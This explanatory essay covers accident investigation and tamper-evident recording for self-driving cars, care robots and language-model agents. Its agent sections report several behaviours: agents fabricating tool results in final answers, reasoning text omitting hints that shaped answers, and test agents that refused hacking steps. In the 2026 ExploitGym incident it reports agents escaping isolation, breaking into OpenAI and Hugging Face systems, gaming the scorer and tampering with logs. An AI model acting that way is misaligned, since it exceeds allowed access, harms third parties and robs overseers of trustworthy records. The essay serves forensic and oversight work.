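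The forecast at 5.2 seconds before impact was already wrong, since she was walking. The lidar had only just detected her and couldn't yet give a speed, although the radar had estimated one 0.4 seconds earlier. By 3.9 seconds, the software was using only the positions recorded since its last change of classification, 0.3 seconds before. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about 0.4 metres in that time, but 3.6 metres between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds, which should have been plenty to show that she was crossing the road.

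But the lost history can't be the whole explanation. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying her as a bicycle. She walked about 1.5 metres in that time, yet it still predicted that she would follow the lane. Its assumption about bicycles apparently outweighed her sideways movement. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted a crossing from her speed alone. It never classified her that way, and the NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

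The software did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software began *action suppression*, a one-second delay in which it held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the software was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

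### What would have changed the outcome in Tempe

Without the one-second delay, the car would have started braking at 1.2 seconds but, by a rough calculation from the logged speeds, would still have hit her at about 30 mph. This is because Uber's software also limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the second limit to 20 m/s² per second. With both changes, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

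A correct forecast would have made a much larger difference. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 76 metres away at 20 metres per second, so it could have stopped with a deceleration of

20²/(2 × 76) ≈ 2.6 m/s²,

well within Uber's limits.

Uber tested this by running its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version kept an object's past positions when the object's classification changed, but it also included other changes, so the rerun doesn't show how much keeping those positions contributed. To find out, Uber could have made only that change to the March software. It would first have needed to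 run the March software unchanged and check that its forecasts matched the original log, because otherwise any difference might come from the simulator.

Uber's engineers also knew about this crash when they revised the software. A fairer test would use night-time crossings they had not studied and count how often the car braked unnecessarily. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

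Volvo separately simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system, which came with the car but which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo tried 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17 cases the car didn't have to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a woman who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Uber's rerun is stronger evidence on sensing, because it used what the sensors recorded on a dark road.

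### When the software is wrong about the past

In Tempe, the software correctly recorded that the car had kept going. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi's software was wrong about a collision that had already happened.

The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and filed the firm's review with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

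Exponent set time zero at the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian and aligned the camera views. It then went through the recorded perceptions, predictions and plans frame by frame. The software had tracked the pedestrian correctly before the Nissan hit her. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, so an analyst who scored only the forecasts would have found little wrong. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's own path, not whether they would hit each other.

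Even a correct forecast may lead to a questionable action. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that the car may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

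After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The self-driving car started braking 0.25 seconds before contact because its software had detected an unidentified object ahead, but it had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her. Its collision software then calculated the point of impact from the latest tracking data. The lidar sensors supplying these data detected only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car.

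That conclusion decided what happened next. After a frontal collision with a person, the robotaxi would have made an emergency stop. After a side collision it tried to pull over to the outermost lane, and it began moving about 0.05 seconds after stopping. Several of the software's conclusions conflict with other evidence from the same vehicle:

| Question | Software's conclusion | Other evidence |
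|---|---|---|
| Where did the car hit her? | On its side | Video shows contact with the front bumper |
| Where was she afterwards? | No person tracked | A side camera shows her feet and lower legs |
| Was the car in the outermost lane? | No | Yes, but the map had the lane's edge wrong |
| Why did one wheel turn differently? | The car was in a degraded state | Her legs were obstructing the wheel |

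If an analyst had taken "side collision" as the outcome record, every later action would have looked reasonable. Exponent found the error because the vehicle had also stored video and wheel speeds. An outcome record should link to the raw sensor data behind it, so an investigator can check whether the event happened as described.

The cause also differs from the one in Tempe, where changes in classification made the forecast wrong. Here the error was in the robotaxi's estimate of the pedestrian's position. Exponent concluded that classification made no difference to the robotaxi's behaviour after the impact, because its collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. Koopman adds that the car had recently tracked a pedestrian who was hit a few feet away and had then lost track of her, and that this should have been enough to keep it stationary until a remote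 operator had checked.

A recording triggered by an impact needs to continue until the vehicle has finished moving. According to Koopman, the robotaxi sent its remote staff a three-second video that covered only the collision. The car took 8.8 seconds to reach its final stop.

### Checking claims about a human driver

Exponent also considered whether a human driver would have hit the pedestrian. It allowed two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds, but the robotaxi reached her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided the collision.

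The margin is smaller than this suggests. A braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed, so it can start braking less than 1.1 seconds before the expected impact and still stop in time. Exponent itself calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her entirely by requesting the brakes 0.78 seconds before contact. If a human could brake equally well, the time available to react was

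2.9 − 0.78 ≈ 2.1 seconds.

That is just inside Exponent's range, so an unusually quick driver might have stopped. Exponent's conclusion still holds for most drivers who first reacted when the Nissan hit her. But she had stopped in the Nissan's lane 4.7 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, and a driver who saw the danger then would have had nearly four seconds to react.

The same figure is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. Software that took a second to react would still have had a second to spare. The blacked-out parts of the review may contain an explanation. Stanford CIS (2024) described the review as heavily redacted, and Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and stated that it could not guarantee their accuracy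 or completeness.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

We can check roughly what this claim assumes. Suppose that both drivers brake at 8 m/s² and that the car's impact speed was 6 mph. In metres per second, 14 mph is 6.26 and 6 mph is 2.68, so the human must have started braking

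(6.26² − 2.68²)/(2 × 8) = 2.0 metres

closer to the child. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in about a quarter of a second. It is plausible that a computer would react that much faster than an attentive person.

However, small differences in reaction time change the result. A human who reacted a tenth of a second sooner would have hit the child at about 12 mph, and one who reacted a tenth of a second later at about 16 mph. The starting speed matters even more. If the child had run out at the same distance from the car, a driver who had already slowed to 12 mph because of the school would have stopped in time, despite reacting later than the computer. The car would have covered less ground during the reaction and then needed only 1.8 metres to stop, compared with 3.6 metres from 17 mph.

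To check such a claim properly, an outsider would need:

- the sensor recording from several seconds before the child appeared
- the car's speed and braking throughout
- the event that starts the human's reaction time in the model, and the range of times it allows
- the reason for the human's starting speed, ideally with measurements of how fast people drive past that school
- the results for the whole range, including any cases in which the human avoids the child.

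After one of its cars hit a pedestrian, Cruise stated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its updated software would have kept the car stationary after the collision. An outsider with the updated software and the recording could test this claim. But software that never moved a car after a collision would also pass, and it would sometimes leave a damaged car in fast traffic. The outsider should therefore also test collisions after which pulling over is safer.

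### What vehicle rules require

The Tempe investigators had Uber's forecasts because Uber stored them for its own development. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules held between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. The NTSB compared this data with Uber's log and found that the two agreed on the car's movements. The comparison helped check the speeds, but it couldn't confirm what Uber's software had predicted.

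Ordinary *event data recorders* can similarly meet US rules without storing any detected objects or predicted paths. The rules cover measurements such as speed, braking, accelerator use and crash force. For years they required only five seconds of data from before a crash, but in December 2024 NHTSA decided to lengthen this to 20 seconds. The extra time would help show how a driver approached a hazard.

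UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. It requires a separate *data storage system for automated driving*, mainly to establish whether the human or the system was driving. The storage system logs events such as when the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The regulation does not require it to log predicted paths, and time stamps need to be accurate only to within a second. That is coarse for a crash like the one in Tempe, where the software detected the emergency, waited and abandoned collision avoidance all within the last 1.2 seconds.

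The forecasts take up too little space to justify leaving them out. Thirty seconds of them from the warehouse robot described earlier would take only about 3 megabytes. Agreeing on a format would be harder, because companies divide up the driving task differently and some driving software produces no separate forecast. A rule could still require a company to store whatever forecasts its planner uses, along with a description of their format.

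### Staged accidents with robots

Real accidents can show whether a recorder's data were useful, but investigators rarely know everything that happened, so they can't fully check their findings. RoboTIPS, a British research project that developed the ethical black box for robots, planned to stage accidents instead. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) sets out a protocol for staging one in a laboratory furnished as a flat.

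In a staged accident, an actor plays an 85-year-old woman who lives alone with an assistance robot. In the scenario the researchers based it on, a neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor. The robot is moving around aimlessly and has not called for help, and bruises on her legs could have come from the robot running into them. The neighbour and a paramedic are volunteers with no background in robotics, and nobody warns them about the accident. They respond to the scene and then write statements. Outside investigators receive these statements and the recorder's data, and have one day to work out what happened. The researchers film the investigators but do not join them.

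In this scenario, the neighbour arrives after the fall, so the recorder could cover a period that the witnesses missed. If the robot has touch sensors, their readings could show whether it ran into the woman while she was standing or after she was on the floor. A record of the robot's internal state could show whether it had detected that she had stopped moving. If it had, the fault lay in its response or in the call.

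Some questions would remain open. The robot might have touched her leg two seconds before she fell, but she might also have felt dizzy, which only she could report. The witnesses could supply facts that no sensor recorded, such as a loose rug that the paramedic moved aside.

*How to investigate when a robot causes an accident* (The Next Web, 2022), written by a RoboTIPS researcher, gives the example of a care robot that fails to respond to a call for help. A loud fan may have drowned out the call, or the robot may have had trouble understanding the person's speech. An investigator could tell which happened by comparing a recording of the sound with the robot's interpretation of it.

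RoboTIPS also planned software that would let users ask a robot why it had just done something and get an answer in ordinary language. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues caution in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that investigators should not treat the robot's account as neutral, but weigh it with evidence from witnesses and experts. This is sensible because an explanation based on a faulty perception will repeat the fault. For example, the Cruise robotaxi mistook its crash for a side collision, so if asked why it had moved, it could only have answered that it was pulling over after one.

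The protocol has a weakness as a test of the recorder. The investigators receive the data and the statements together, so a correct finding doesn't show which of them led to it. The researchers could give one team only the statements, another only the data and a third both, then compare their findings with what the actor and the researchers know happened. They would need several teams of each kind, because some investigators are better than others. All the teams should work from the same staged accident. As Webb and colleagues point out, a robot responds to the people around it, so two performances of the same script would leave different data in the recorder.

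## Reconstructing what a language-model agent did

In the vehicle crashes, investigators could check the software's conclusions against video and wheel speeds. A language-model agent's trace is mostly text, and the model under investigation wrote much of it. Investigators therefore have to separate the entries that record events from the model's descriptions of them.

### Events and the model's account of them

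Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out a temporary folder and later finds that her invoices are missing. If nobody has altered the trace, its entries support these conclusions:

| Entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: "These are old temporary files" | The model generated this text | Whether this belief led to the deletion |
| Model's request: delete folder A | The model asked for this deletion | Whether the software ran it unchanged |
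| Command executed: delete folder A | The software sent this command | What the command did |
| Tool result: "12 files deleted" | The tool returned this text | Which files are gone |
| Final answer: "I removed 12 temporary files" | The user received this message | Whether it is true |

Software between the model and the tool can change a command before running it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) made such changes deliberately, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Software intercepted an agent's first tool call and changed one detail, such as London to Manchester. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, this raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%.

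In 286 of those pairs, the agent was right without the change and wrong with it. In 157 of the 286, it never repeated the call with the correct detail, although its own request had been correct in 152 of the 157. An investigator who had only the executed commands would have blamed the model for those 152 errors.

Final answers are even less reliable. Gurram tested 13 models and found that agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, and GPT-4o had no such runs. The true rates are probably higher, because his detection rule missed about a third of the cases that another language model flagged.

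The main cause was a flaw in the surrounding software, which ended the run as soon as the model wrote a final answer. If the same reply also requested a tool call, the tool never ran. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model used no tool. With a standard tool-calling interface, one of the open models made tool calls in 93.5% of runs, up from 61%. All these models are now old, and the rates don't apply to other agents.

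This makes it riskier to use an agent's own reports as outcome records. If a model writes its answer before the tool has run, the answer can only be a prediction, and the log would record it as an outcome. Human readers may not notice. In a sample of 85 runs, at least two of Gurram's three annotators accepted eight answers for which no tool had run.

### Reasoning text as evidence

Reasoning text can contain aims and expectations that don't appear in any tool call. If an agent wrote "this folder holds only temporary files" just before deleting a folder of invoices, it was probably wrong about what the folder contained. But the reasoning text may omit whatever influenced the model most.

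Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are out of date, but the reasoning of newer models isn't necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than before.

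Silence in the reasoning text is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that instructions hidden in a web page influenced the agent. If influenced agents mention the instructions 25% of the time and other agents never do, finding no mention lowers the probability only to

0.5 × 0.75/(0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

A mention would be much stronger evidence, since an agent that wasn't influenced would have little reason to write one.

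The investigator can also compare the text with the actions that followed. If the agent wrote that it would make a backup first, there should be a copy command before the deletion. If there isn't one, the text was a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, and the investigator should give less weight to the agent's other stated intentions.

### Three kinds of replay

An investigator can replay an agent's run in three ways, which answer different questions.

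| What runs again | What comes from storage | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Model outputs and tool results | What happened, and in what order? |
| The model | The model's inputs | Would the model make the same choice again? |
| The tools and surrounding software | The model's outputs | What does the action do? |

*NovaFabric*, the recorder mentioned earlier, has a "forensic" mode that only displays the stored records. Its "exact" mode runs the same model in the same environment, and its "semantic" mode can use a different model and compare the meaning of the answers. The default mode, "mocked", reruns the agent's software but supplies the stored model replies instead of calling the model.

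The developer tested the mocked mode on ten recorded runs of an agent that decides whether software is ready for release. None of the replays called a live model, but only two finished within the five-minute limit. The others got stuck because the recorder doesn't supply stored tool results, so the agent's software tried to contact other machines again.

This can be dangerous if those machines are still running, because replaying the folder deletion could delete whatever is in the folder now. *NovaFabric* therefore classifies tools by how much they can change. It replaces any tool above the permitted level with a harmless substitute, unless the investigator allows the real tool to run.

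The tests also revealed faults in the recorder. An early version failed to record any network calls, file changes or human approvals, and gave no error message. Another fault mislabeled tool results in the replay records as coming from storage. The developer has fixed both. A simple precaution is to run a script that changes a known number of files and check that the log contains the same number of entries.

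In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) replayed single actions to check an auditing program's warnings. They studied a marketing agent at an e-commerce company. Sending a campaign draft to an outside platform is routine, but it breaks company policy if the draft contains internal cost prices. The auditing program, a language model, uses the earlier steps to infer what the draft contains and where it is going, then predicts whether sending it would break a policy.

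The researchers then replayed each flagged action in a sandbox with no connection to real systems. They counted a warning only if fixed rules found a violation in the sandbox's event log, so they had an outcome for each predicted violation without causing harm. Over four weeks, the violation rate was 8% when they counted only what had happened and 61% when they counted proposed actions that would have broken a policy, such as sending a draft that contained restricted information.

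The earlier steps were needed to find most of these violations. On 100 constructed cases, a checker that saw only the final action found 9% of the violations, while the auditing program found 96%. Cong and colleagues designed the cases to look harmless without the earlier steps, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work.

The sandbox can produce wrong outcomes because it starts from the auditing program's reconstruction. If the program wrongly concludes that a draft contains cost prices, the replay will use a draft that contains them and confirm the error. Saving a copy of the actual draft would avoid this. Replaying a random sample of unflagged actions would also help, since replaying flagged actions can't reveal violations that the program missed.

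### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A language model often gives different outputs for the same input even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the next token with the highest score and so should give the same output each time. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero received different marks on about 15% of tasks.

One cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits,

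(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101.

A provider's server processes requests from several customers together, in a *batch*. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software may divide long sums differently for different sizes. This slightly changes the scores of the possible next tokens. The highest-scoring token usually stays the same, but if two are almost tied, their order may switch. All the later text then builds on a different token.

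Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

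The researchers then rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the new software.

An agent adds further sources of variation, because a tool may return something different the second time. To repeat a run exactly, an investigator needs:

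- the same model weights and the complete text the model received, including hidden instructions
- the temperature, other settings and any random seed
- the same serving software, drivers and type of chip
- the original batch sizes, or software whose results don't depend on them
- every tool result, and any files, dates and times that the agent's software read.

Someone who rents a model can usually store the messages and tool results but cannot access the weights or the server. *NovaFabric*'s exact mode will not run if the original components are missing. This is better than substituting a newer model without notice, which could lead an investigator to blame or clear the wrong model.

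If an exact repeat is impossible, the investigator can give the model the same input many times and count how often it makes the same choice. If it deletes the invoices in 30 of 100 reruns, the deletion was fairly typical behaviour for that model and input. If it never deletes them, the trace could still be genuine, because an action with a 3% chance of occurring in each run would fail to appear in any of 100 reruns about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

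These reruns should start just before the decisive step. Even if the model had a 99% chance of repeating each of 300 steps, it would repeat the whole sequence only about 5% of the time.

### Whether the record can settle the question

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that an agent's records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. For the missing invoices, they correspond to these questions:

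| Condition | Question |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Which files did the agent delete, and with what command? |
| Lifecycle coverage | Was this its first attempt, or a retry after the software blocked it? |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor tell whether the agent had the approval it needed? |
| Responsibility attribution | Which user, agent or add-on program started the deletion? |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust that nobody changed the record? |

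Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from the log, an auditor can't determine whether the agent followed the rule, however many other entries the log contains. For example, if agents may delete files only with the user's approval but the log has no approval field, the correct verdict is "undecidable" instead of "no violation found".

A log could meet all five conditions without recording what result the agent expected. An auditor might then be unable to tell whether the agent made a wrong forecast or pursued the wrong goal.

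A missing entry can be ambiguous too. If the log has a field for approvals but no entry for this deletion, nobody may have approved it, or the software may have failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase. An approval phase that starts and ends without an approval would then look different from one that the software never recorded.

Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, to show how far current software is from meeting these conditions. The scan found 617 security problems and rated 269 critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. They argue that software with such basic problems is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure the records, and an agent with an insecure tool could still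 keep a complete log of how that tool was used.

The paper's evidence on delay is more direct. Software that checked and recorded each tool call before running it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to reply.

Nian and colleagues also present a method that auditors can use when the logs are gone. It slightly changes each agent's word choices as the agent writes, following a pattern set by a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

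In a harder test that removed all information identifying the agents, the method scored only 22% to 24% at naming the right agent, while other methods scored 0% to 4%. Choosing at random among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods scored far below that, which suggests that the test used a stricter standard than a simple choice among agents. Either way, a score of 24% is too low to assign blame.

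The developer also has to set up this method before the incident, and the method identifies only who wrote a text. It might show which of five agents wrote the message about the temporary folder, but it couldn't recover the list of deleted files.

### Searching thousands of traces

An analyst can read one log in full, but not thousands. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* describes how to combine reading with automated searches. The analyst chooses a question, collects the logs in a database, reads some of them and decides which specific signs would help answer the question. Programs called *scanners* then search every log for those signs, and the analyst tests the resulting patterns statistically.

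In the guide's example, agents scored unexpectedly low on a test of hacking skills. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that the agents sometimes declined to continue because a step was "too dangerous". They built a scanner for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but it missed refusals that used other words. If they had stopped there, they would have underestimated how often the agents refused.

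The guide also warns that analysts often skip the manual reading, or treat a pattern they noticed while browsing as an established result. They may also overlook the agent's surroundings. In the AgentHarm benchmark, the model saw error messages with a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could have revealed that it was in a test. Researchers discovered this only later.

The guide's example removes incomplete runs before the analysis. This makes sense for comparing scores, but an incident investigation needs to keep those runs, because one that ended abruptly may have caused the damage.

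It also recommends reading extra cases from rare groups, which distorts simple counts. Suppose 1,000 runs failed and 9,000 succeeded. An analyst reads 100 of each and finds cheating in 20 of the failures and two of the successes. Cheating appears in 11% of the runs she read, but her estimate for all 10,000 should be

(1,000 × 20% + 9,000 × 2%)/10,000 = 3.8%.

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, a scanner that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 90 runs with cheating and 495 without. Someone has to read the flagged runs before anyone quotes the total.

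### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident mainly involved an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

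OpenAI published its own technical report and let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators had transcripts of the agents' runs, including reasoning text, and the messages agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. In a 29 July update to its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was also working with CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its account of what the agents did in its own network and in Hugging Face's.

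Neither OpenAI's nor Hugging Face's records were enough on their own to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face knew about the attack, while OpenAI had the records of the agents behind it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

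**Coordination.** noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board and 700 took part in the attack. The messages were created during the contact itself, so they are stronger evidence of it than an agent's later description of working with others. To show that a message influenced another agent, an investigator also has to find it in that agent's input before the action in question. Rerunning that agent in a sealed sandbox, with and without the message, would test whether the message made a difference.

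In an early account in July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass ExploitGym. METR's investigation later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored their work operated.

The order of events supports the later account. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats. If they could already cheat, they had less need for the answers and more reason to study the scoring program. But the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim, and a single agent could have had both aims.

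The investigators also used AI systems to study the agents. In posts reproduced by The Code, one investigator wrote that they had no strong reason to think these systems would sabotage the work. The investigator thought they understood some topics in the agents' reasoning fairly well overall, such as whether the agents knew their behaviour was unwanted. That claim concerns patterns across many transcripts, which may be reliable even if the reasoning text in any single transcript is not.

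Greenblatt reported that the agents also tried to tamper with logs, and according to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. If the fakes were spread at random, they would hardly change an estimate of how many agents took part. But an agent has most reason to fake records of something it wants to hide, so the fakes could greatly affect conclusions about deception. Investigators should check important transcripts against records that the agents could not edit.

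The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered a shorter period than OpenAI's own. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although Redwood's version of the report lists 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described signs that the company had missed. Both date ranges exclude May, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of how the behaviour began.

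Where the two reports agree, they aren't fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and said beforehand that the outside assessment would inform its own report. OpenAI also redacted parts of the investigators' report. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, the redacted parts weren't important to their conclusions, but readers can't check this.

OpenAI also claims in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. An outsider could test this by running those safeguards on the stored transcripts. The test would also need to include thousands of ordinary runs to measure false alarms.

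An ordinary agent trace has no field for the expected result, so an investigator would have to look for the agents' expectations in their reasoning text and messages. It is unclear how many of the agents wrote expectations specific enough to compare with what happened.

Such forecasts would have helped most in determining the agents' motives. An agent looking for answers might have written "this file should contain the solutions" before opening it, while one studying the scorer would have expected scoring code. The investigators could then have checked what each file contained and whether the agent kept searching once it had found what it expected. They would still have needed to treat the forecasts cautiously, because agents willing to tamper with logs might also have written false forecasts.

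## Making changes to a log detectable

A prediction record is good evidence only if investigators can tell whether someone changed it after the accident. Suppose the warehouse robot forecast a 97% chance that the aisle would stay clear, and someone later changes the figure to 60%. The planner now seems to have ignored a warning, so the company that wrote the forecasting software escapes blame.

The robot's operator usually holds the log and may want to avoid liability. An intruder may want to hide a break-in. An AI agent may also be able to reach its own log, and agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with theirs. Any of them might make these changes:

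| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Edit | Replace 97% with 60% |
| Deletion | Remove the entry in which the robot detected the worker |
| Reordering | Put the order to brake before the collision instead of after it |
| Cutting off the end | Remove the last ten seconds and blame a power failure |
| Full rewrite | Replace the whole log with a consistent false one |
| Different versions | Give the insurer one log and the regulator another |

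Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that cryptography can't stop anyone from deleting a file. Preventing deletion takes a medium that nobody can erase, such as paper, which is why Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a network computer. People can still change a *tamper-evident log*, but an investigator can detect that they did.

### Hash chains

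A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or *hash*. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Storing a hash next to each entry isn't enough, because someone who changes the entry can replace its hash too. A *hash chain* makes each hash depend on the one before:

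h(i) = H(h(i−1), i, entry i)

We can see the effect with a function that is far too simple for real use. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds 11 times the entry's number, adds the forecast and keeps the last three digits of the result. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

| Entry | Forecast | Hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 109 | 109 |
| 2 | 97% | 152 | 115 |
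| 3 | 95% | 752 | 383 |
| 4 | 96% | 964 | 311 |

If someone changes only the forecast in entry 2, an investigator who recalculates its hash gets 115, but the log contains 152. If the person who changed the forecast also replaces 152 with 115, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

Even a harmless change, such as a program rewriting 0.97 as 0.970, registers as a change to the data, so the log needs one fixed format for every value. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a format with strict rules for numbers and the order of fields.

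A chain has two weaknesses. No later hash depends on the last entry, so anyone can cut off the end and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Someone who holds the whole log can also change entry 2, recalculate every later hash and store 115, 383 and 311, and the false log will pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 48 microseconds per entry for chained logging, and at that rate recalculating a million hashes would take less than a minute.

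### External anchors and timestamps

To prevent an undetected rewrite, the operator can regularly send the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as a regulator or an insurer. If the regulator received 964 after entry 4, a log that gives 311 at that point is not the original. The hash the regulator holds is an *external anchor*, which takes up only 32 bytes with a real hash function and can reveal a change to any earlier entry.

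Entries written since the last anchor have no such protection. If the robot sends an anchor every hour on the hour and hits the worker at 14:02, the operator has until 15:00 to rewrite the entries from the two minutes before the collision. The robot should therefore also send an anchor as soon as it detects a collision.

An anchor can also help prove when an entry existed. A *timestamping authority* receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) explains that such a timestamp shows that the data existed no later than that time, but not exactly when someone created them. This is enough for a prediction record, which has to show that the forecast existed before the outcome.

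An hourly timestamp is enough for forecasts of slow outcomes, such as whether a guest will enjoy a hotel next week. But to prove that the robot's four-second forecast came before the outcome, the timestamp has to arrive within four seconds. With hourly timestamps, a dishonest operator could write both the forecast and the outcome at 14:30, with the forecast first. The robot would have to send its forecasts to an outside recorder continuously to rule this out.

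### Keys that the machine erases

Some machines are often offline and can't send anchors regularly. Schneier and Kelsey designed a method for them in the 1990s. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute a tag, hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key:

tag(i) = MAC(A(i), h(i))

A(i+1) = H(A(i))

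Here A(i) is the key for entry i, and MAC is a *message authentication code*, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key.

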